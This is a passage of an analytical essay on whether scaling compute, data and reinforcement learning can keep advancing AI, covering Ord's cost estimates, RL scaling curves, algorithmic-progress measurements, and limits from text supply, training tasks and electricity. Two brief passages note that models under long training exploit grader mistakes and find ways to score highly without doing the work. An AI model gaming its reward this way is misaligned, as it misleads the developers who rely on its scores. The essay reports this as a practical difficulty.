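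The best-known figure in Ord's essay is that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Citing Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), Ord takes this to be worth about as much as letting a model think 1,000 times longer, which is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, and six of them multiply to a million.

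The millionfold figure is much less certain than the rule behind it, because small errors in the number of tenfold increases change it greatly. Using the exact ratios from the table instead of a factor of two gives about 280,000 or 640,000. If 100 times the pretraining were worth only 200 times the thinking, Ord's method would give 40,000.

Even 40,000 times more compute would be impractical now, because reinforcement learning is no longer a small share of training compute. When it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, or 5.5-fold. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025, and Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages have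 since begun to overtake pretraining. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase in compute would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of the same size as the original and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and concluded that longer thinking was the only form of compute scaling left. The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 has made that conclusion out of date. His point about cost still holds, since the early gains from reinforcement learning required little compute mainly because developers had started from almost nothing.

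### The reply from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but disputes how strongly the data support it. OpenAI's charts have few data points, and the original version had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had by then partly addressed the missing numbers with a version of the o1 chart that shows relative compute.

A more important objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the score rose more than twice as steeply with their recipe, ScaleRL, as with a widely used older one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the numbers don't apply directly. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while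 it was a small part of the cost, and developers have probably improved their recipes and training tasks a lot since then.

Epoch AI also expects the cost of long thinking to fall. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. The savings on real work may be smaller than the trend suggests, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

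These replies depend largely on better methods. They help the case for scaling if "scaling" includes the improvements that laboratories make every year. Under pure scaling, where the methods behind the o1 and o3 charts stay the same, Ord's estimate is mostly unaffected.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to find out how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

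R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

B was about 2 in one set of ScaleRL runs. With B = 2, training reaches 10% of the possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing. Ord's rule implies a much flatter curve. If scores could run from 0 to 100%, a climb from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute would give a B of only 0.3. The two values come from very different tests, since Khatri and colleagues measured a small model on problems of the same kind as those in its training. Given this contrast, we can infer little about reinforcement learning in general from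 a single slope.

The curves predicted later results well. For their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the result at 100,000 was close to the curve's prediction.

Several choices changed the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Without this precision, the software that writes the attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts training. The formula that turns advantages into updates also changed the ceiling, as did larger batches of problems. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Other choices mostly changed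 how quickly training approached the ceiling.

More reinforcement learning on a fixed model with a fixed recipe therefore eventually stops helping on a given set of problems. Any such curve has to flatten because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the plateau isn't a limit on ability in general. Harder problems would start a new curve. Larger models and longer attempts also raise the ceiling, and pure scaling allows both.

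The ceiling is hard to locate before training gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the sigmoid.

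The two scaling regimes also reinforce each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess because they could repeat the whole training process many times and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. As the total training budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. A language model they trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

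If this holds for frontier models, Ord's method understates what scaling can do, because it treats reinforcement learning as if the pretrained model never improved. The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 should have made each further unit of reinforcement learning more productive.

### How little a pass or fail teaches

A single pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both outcomes are equally likely. With a pass rate p, the average information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At a pass rate of 1%, this is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always a failure and so is easy to predict.

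In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, one training step can generate 768 attempts of up to 14,336 tokens each, a total of about 11 million tokens. The results contain at most 768 bits, one per attempt. Chinchilla's pretraining loss of 1.94 equals about 2.8 bits per token, so the same number of tokens in pretraining would supply around 31 million bits, or 40,000 times as many.

Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than learning from existing text. The model also has to write its attempts one token at a time, which takes much more chip time than reading existing text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that the chips spend much of that time moving data in and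 out of memory, and that attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

These ratios exaggerate the practical disadvantage. Much of the information in ordinary text is arbitrary, such as an author's choice between two synonyms, whereas the result of an attempt is direct evidence of whether the model can do the task. A pretrained model also needs relatively little new information if it already has several strategies and only has to learn which one works, since choosing one of eight takes three bits.

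A constant disadvantage would not explain the shallow slope in Ord's charts either, because if reinforcement learning always needed 40,000 times as much compute, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The slope becomes shallower when attempts get longer during training, because each result then takes more compute and still provides at most one bit of information. Developers most want to improve their models on longer tasks, so this problem is likely to grow.

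### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among strategies a model already has, pretraining may limit what it can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

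The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did. The pattern also appeared on coding problems and problems with images.

For example, suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on a test. It scores 2% with one attempt but over 99% with 256. Suppose training then makes it solve 60% of the problems every time and never solve the rest. It now scores 60% with either one attempt or 256. It has become far more reliable but solves a narrower range of problems.

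Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers took the hardest problems that the original model had solved in one set and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The original models also gave high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made good reasoning easier to sample but added no new kinds of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's output did widen the range of problems it could solve.

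Later experiments support part of this conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised scores with one attempt and lowered them with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. The chance of success within 16 attempts hardly changed, except for the smallest model.

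Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies a model used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The researchers show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

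Most of this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. For long tasks, however, this can amount to a new ability. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but no practical number of attempts would have made it useful for the whole task. The same is almost certainly true of the long proofs that AI systems produced in November 2026.

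Yue and colleagues also tested fairly small models after short training runs, and they suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. Their results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning at today's scale has the same limit.

### How much the second regime has added

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit changes slope on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. For scale, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fit uses only 17 models, so the speed-up could plausibly be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

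Reasoning models are not the obvious cause, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the change ends in August 2024 and OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. The method may explain the early date, since fitting two connected lines to a sudden jump can place the bend before the jump. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. This approach gave the best forecasts on three of four measures. It showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and progress two to three times faster among those models.

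OpenAI's models offer a more direct comparison. Epoch AI scores the first GPT-4o at 128, o1 at 142 and o3 at 147, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger pretraining run, scored 137. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking therefore seem to have added about 19 points to a model of GPT-4o's quality, roughly twice as much as the larger pretraining run. These gains are rough estimates because GPT-4o's score could plausibly be anywhere from 118 to 131.

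Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates the same effect across many companies. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, so outsiders can measure their loss directly. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% range 35% to 75%) remained without any improvement in pretraining loss. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

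Scale accounts for only part of that 52%. Release date is a proxy for everything that changed after pretraining, including better recipes and training tasks as well as more compute. Some open-weight developers also train on the output of stronger models, which leading laboratories can't do at the frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. The 52% is best read as a rough upper estimate of what extra compute in the second regime contributed.

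### Tasks that no program can check

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures. Two of them cover mainly programming or mathematics, and the third, the ECI, draws heavily on both. Programs can check answers in these fields, and laboratories have trained models for them directly. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Much of what people do at work, such as judging whether a business plan is sound or an essay is worth reading, has no quick test of success.

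The second regime could still lead to general ability if skill at checkable tasks carried over to other work. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help in every field. Forecasts from the fitted curves were also less reliable for code and planning than for mathematics.

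To explain the mixed results, the researchers propose that training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems and suppresses the rest. Suppose a model facing a new task picks among four strategies 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and training on mathematics keeps only the first two. If the new task requires the second strategy, the model's chance of picking it rises from 30% to 43%, because 30/(40 + 30) ≈ 0.43. If the task requires the third, the chance falls from 20% to zero. Real training is less absolute, but the example shows how the same training can help with one task and harm another.

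This is only indirect evidence about work that can't be checked, since the tests in other fields also had to be scored. Cheng and colleagues' models were small and trained on one or two subjects, whereas leading laboratories train on a much wider mixture. That should preserve more strategies and make harmful forgetting less likely, but it doesn't guarantee improvement on tasks unlike any in the mixture.

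Developers can try to extend the training to such tasks by having another language model grade the answers. The reward is then only as accurate as the grader, and long training will favour answers that exploit its mistakes. Developers can also build checks for more kinds of work. This still counts as pure scaling because new tasks are more data, but compute alone doesn't supply them, since somebody first has to specify what a good result looks like.

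## How much past progress came from scale and how much from better methods

Forecasts that scaling will lead to AGI usually extrapolate from past progress. But developers kept changing their methods during that period, so the record doesn't show what scaling alone can achieve. Better methods probably account for about half of recent progress, though the split is very uncertain, partly because many improvements in method help only when compute grows too.

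### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If one year's method needs 10^22 operations to reach a given score and the next year's needs a third as many, efficiency tripled that year. Companies rarely retrain old models with new methods and publish the result, so outsiders usually estimate this progress statistically.

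Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens grow by a constant factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14), a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of open models.

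Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, although nobody has directly observed a gain that large. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the combined growth.

A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the ECI. They then assumed this relationship:

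S = k ln C + b

The gain from more compute can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one training recipe. On average, the capability score rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural log of training compute. Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 to the score each year. A developer who wanted the same score a year later could therefore lower the log of compute by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and use about a sixth of the compute.

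The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains, the third gives 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. In the same data, leading models improve by 0.55 points a year, of which about 0.3 would have come with compute held constant. This is why methods are credited with half of the progress, but their share could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths.

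Estimates are much higher when they measure how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that this requirement fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Later models could easily beat such inefficient ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the frontier is progressing.

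### Better data and better models

"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates includes everything except the amount of compute, including better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued, mostly from its author's experience, that much of the gain came from data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

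Patel and Han took published model recipes, which specify the architecture, optimiser and similar choices, and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and text from different years, using up to 10^19 operations per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the newest collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use more sophisticated filters. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would have been unfair when the models had trained on different text.

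At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Progress at threefold a year would have produced a 729-fold reduction.

The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations would train a network of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion already in the 2019 collection. The experiment therefore mostly measured the benefit of better text and could hardly detect the benefit of more text, which a frontier run needs. Patel and Han also point out that small networks have little capacity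 to spare for poor text. Large networks can absorb more of it, and filtering too strictly would mean training them on the same text many times.

The small scale also hides much of the value of work on models. Very large training runs can become unstable, exceed the chips' memory or take too long, and much research goes into preventing this. Patel and Han therefore think that better model recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. A run of 10^19 operations seldom has these problems, so it shows little of the benefit of solving them.

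### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Companies know how much compute they use for training, but outsiders have to guess. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations, and some of these advanced the frontier. In early 2024, Ho and colleagues had put frontier training runs at about 10^25 operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much compute. The trend that Genewein and colleagues describe would have given about 27 times as much after two and a half years.

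IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says this limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, which are among Anthropic's strongest models, having used more. The IT之家 article also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figures may not describe the rest of the industry.

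In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gain came after pretraining, but it could reflect more reinforcement learning as well as better methods.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Some methods help more as compute grows, but all of these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier on compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old architecture and as C^(−q) with a new one, where q is larger than p. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old architecture needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the new architecture's compute advantage grows as C^(q/p − 1). With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, that advantage becomes ten times larger whenever compute grows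 10,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier type of network that processes text one token at a time, grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Most later changes, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, gave less than a twofold gain each, and together they improved small and large models about equally.

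These results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM when extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the move to Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. At the smallest scales, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

This makes any yearly rate of progress depend on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even though the method never changes, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which implies no yearly progress. Some of the progress that researchers have credited to better methods therefore came from scaling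 up existing ones.

Comparing each year's methods with the previous year's reduces this distortion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. It calculates that the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, which suggests that methods improved about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the old scale, they might match an old model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between the two estimates is the part of the improvement that needed extra compute. No company has published such a comparison, so the real size of that part is unknown.

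Compute may also limit which methods researchers discover. Henry Josephson concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He also worked on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of which innovations depend on compute. A reader of the first article replied on LessWrong that researchers had first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale.

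Part of the answer may be that small experiments are harder to do well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained networks with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger networks work well with a wider range of settings, so careless tuning distorts small experiments most. With careful tuning, they could tell from small models which placement of the transformer's normalisation layers becomes better as models grow, a question that once took the field years to settle.

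Small tests can identify some methods that work at scale, but their predictions of the exact loss are still unreliable, and research on data probably needs other techniques. Even so, Lourie and colleagues note that experiments now cost more than the final training run. Companies use a great deal of compute to find methods that reduce the compute needed for the finished model.

### Small steps or breakthroughs

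Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in efficiency to many incremental changes. Whether this is right depends largely on how much the transformer contributed. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or about 20% of the gains from better methods on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%.

The estimates differ mainly because the 2024 model assumed that the transformer lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the transformer's advantage actually grew with compute, the model would have counted that growth as gradual progress from many small improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change their result a lot. They also left out gains from better data,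 and adding Patel and Han's 12-fold estimate for these would lower the transformer's share of the total from 72% to about 55%. The transformer alone therefore plausibly accounts for around half of the improvement in pretraining methods between 2012 and 2023.

The claim about small steps fits pretraining since 2019 much better. All the recipes in Patel and Han's experiment used transformers, and most of the gain came from years of work on collecting and filtering text.

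Reasoning models are a second exception. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, not counting the extra compute used for longer thinking. At sixfold a year, that equals about 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The speed-up they detected in 2024 is weak evidence by itself, because their test gives false positives in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The large performance gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal pretraining loss, is stronger evidence that the new training method mattered.

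### What the record implies for each reading of scaling

The record gives little support to forecasts that progress would continue at its past rate if methods stopped improving. If better methods supplied about half of the recent gains, progress without them would have been about half as fast. The slowdown would have been much greater if methods had stopped improving before the transformer. Matching a 2023 model with an LSTM would take 3,360 times the compute, or almost six more years at the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues use, assuming anyone could train an LSTM that large. The slowdown would be less severe if methods stopped improving today, because some existing methods have an advantage that would keep growing as companies added compute.

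The looser reading allows for ordinary yearly improvements, but forecasters often extend a trend that includes the transformer and reasoning models, which were not ordinary improvements. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9-fold progress a year is closer to the rate from small steps alone. Combined with 3.75-fold yearly growth in physical compute, it gives about 17,500-fold growth in effective compute over five years, about a tenth of the 180,000-fold growth that follows from threefold yearly progress in methods. The 1.9-fold estimate may be too low, because it comes from very small models and leaves out reinforcement learning. Slower growth in compute would probably also slow the gains from methods, because many methods need scale to work well and experiments to discover.

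The broadest reading of "scaling" covers all the progress since the first GPT models, including reasoning, which evolved from the same paradigm. The transformer was a paradigm shift because it replaced the architecture itself, but one such shift since 2012 is too little evidence to estimate when another will come or whether AGI needs one.

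## How far compute, data, power and money can still grow

Pure scaling can continue only as long as developers can obtain and pay for more chips, electricity, text and training tasks. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms.

The hardware factor agrees with newer data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. It barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

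The spending factor depends on whose spending one counts. Epoch AI also has a figure of 2.5, but it measures growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold, which includes better hardware. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the hardware improvement leaves spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. That matches the 70% annual growth in capital spending that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The cost of the largest training runs has risen faster, by 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.49 gives about the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Genewein and colleagues' 3.75-fold growth in physical compute lies between the 2.5-fold rate for the whole industry and the fivefold rate for its largest runs.

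The fivefold trend is uncertain for 2026 because outsiders have little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### How long it takes to halve the reducible loss

Under the published Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, that increase takes ln 90 / ln g years.

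| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to 90-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms all improve | 11.25 | 1.9 |
| The largest runs stay on their trend since 2020 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Hardware and spending grow, algorithms stay fixed | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| Compute grows only as fast as total chip sales | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 11.1 |

With the corrected fit, which needs only a 50-fold increase, the wait is 3.0 years at 3.75-fold growth and 9.6 years at 1.5-fold.

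If spending stopped growing, growth in total computing power would slow gradually, because companies would keep the chips they already have. Suppose yearly purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, and then spending stays flat while the computing power each dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year. If nobody retires old chips, the total stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, then gradually approaches 1.5-fold growth.

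### The stock of human text

Larger pretraining runs need more text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, and that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach the bottom of the range in 2026 and the top in 2028.

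Newer architectures may use up the available text sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse mixture-of-experts models may do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens instead of about 115 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text that developers would filter out.

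Developers can train on the same text more than once, and up to about five passes seem to do little harm. The best amount of data grows roughly with the square root of compute, so five passes support about 25 times as much compute as one. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, that is enough for almost two and a half years of growth. Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video could enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, but only if they improve valuable abilities as much as text does. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) assumed that they would only triple it.

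A fixed supply of text would eventually limit what pretraining can achieve. When a developer splits compute optimally between network size and data, the network's limited size causes 45% to 51% of the reducible loss, depending on how the scaling law is fitted, and limited data causes the rest. A larger network can reduce only the part due to size. Reinforcement learning depends much less on the supply of text. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

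### Training on text that models write

Developers can also train on model output, but doing this carelessly damages the model. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one and found that quality fell. Rare patterns disappear first. If a phrase occurs on average once in a million tokens, a model trained only on a million-token sample has a 37% chance of never seeing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided this collapse if developers kept the original human data and added the generated text to it.

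For a model to improve, the generated text must also be better than what it would normally write. Genewein and colleagues compare the process to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. A language model can likewise use a lot of compute on a problem and then train on its best solutions.

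Language models can generate enough text for pretraining. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. Selecting the good text is harder. In mathematics and programming, a program can do it, so developers can make up for scarce human text by using more compute. In other fields, they need another model to judge the output, and its mistakes then enter the training data. The shortage of human text could therefore still slow pretraining in those fields.

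### The cost of training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks of suitable difficulty, a reliable way to grade each one, and often an environment where the model can act, such as a copy of a website. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people who build or use these environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000.

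These prices are small compared with the cost of compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens, cost $480 at $15 per million tokens. If a developer reuses the task five times, the compute costs $2,400. Mechanize uses this to argue for expensive tasks, which suits companies that sell them, but the calculation also shows that a bad task wastes money on compute even if it was cheap to buy.

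Quality is the tighter limit. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, so graders need many rounds of testing. Tasks also become too easy as models improve, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would replace a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The founder of one company that builds environments said managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for at least 500,000 tasks at these prices. Money can buy more tasks, but if the people who check them cannot keep up, the second regime will grow more slowly than its compute budget allows.

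### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026, the agency projected that demand from all data centres would double by 2030 and demand from AI would triple, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

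Tripling the electricity may support much less compute than developers plan for. Epoch AI's 2024 report found that the energy efficiency of AI chips had improved by about 28% a year. Five more years at that rate, with three times the electricity, would allow about ten times as much computing, whereas 2.5-fold yearly growth would require almost a hundred times as much. The gap could turn out smaller, because in 2025 the world's stock of AI computing power tripled while AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity, though this was partly because many new chips were not yet running.

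The main difficulty is delivering enough power to particular places. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts of peak capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI thought this might reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. A single site that needs more than 3 gigawatts would probably have to draw on the grid, because the largest existing power stations have probably already committed much of their output. The largest American stations have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

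Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, more than nearly any single power station produces. Developers can spread a run over several sites, build gas generators that bypass the grid, or combine solar panels with batteries. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out than pretraining, because copies of a model can generate separate attempts at different sites. Power shortages will therefore probably delay both kinds of training and make them more expensive, with the longest delays for pretraining runs that need one very large site.

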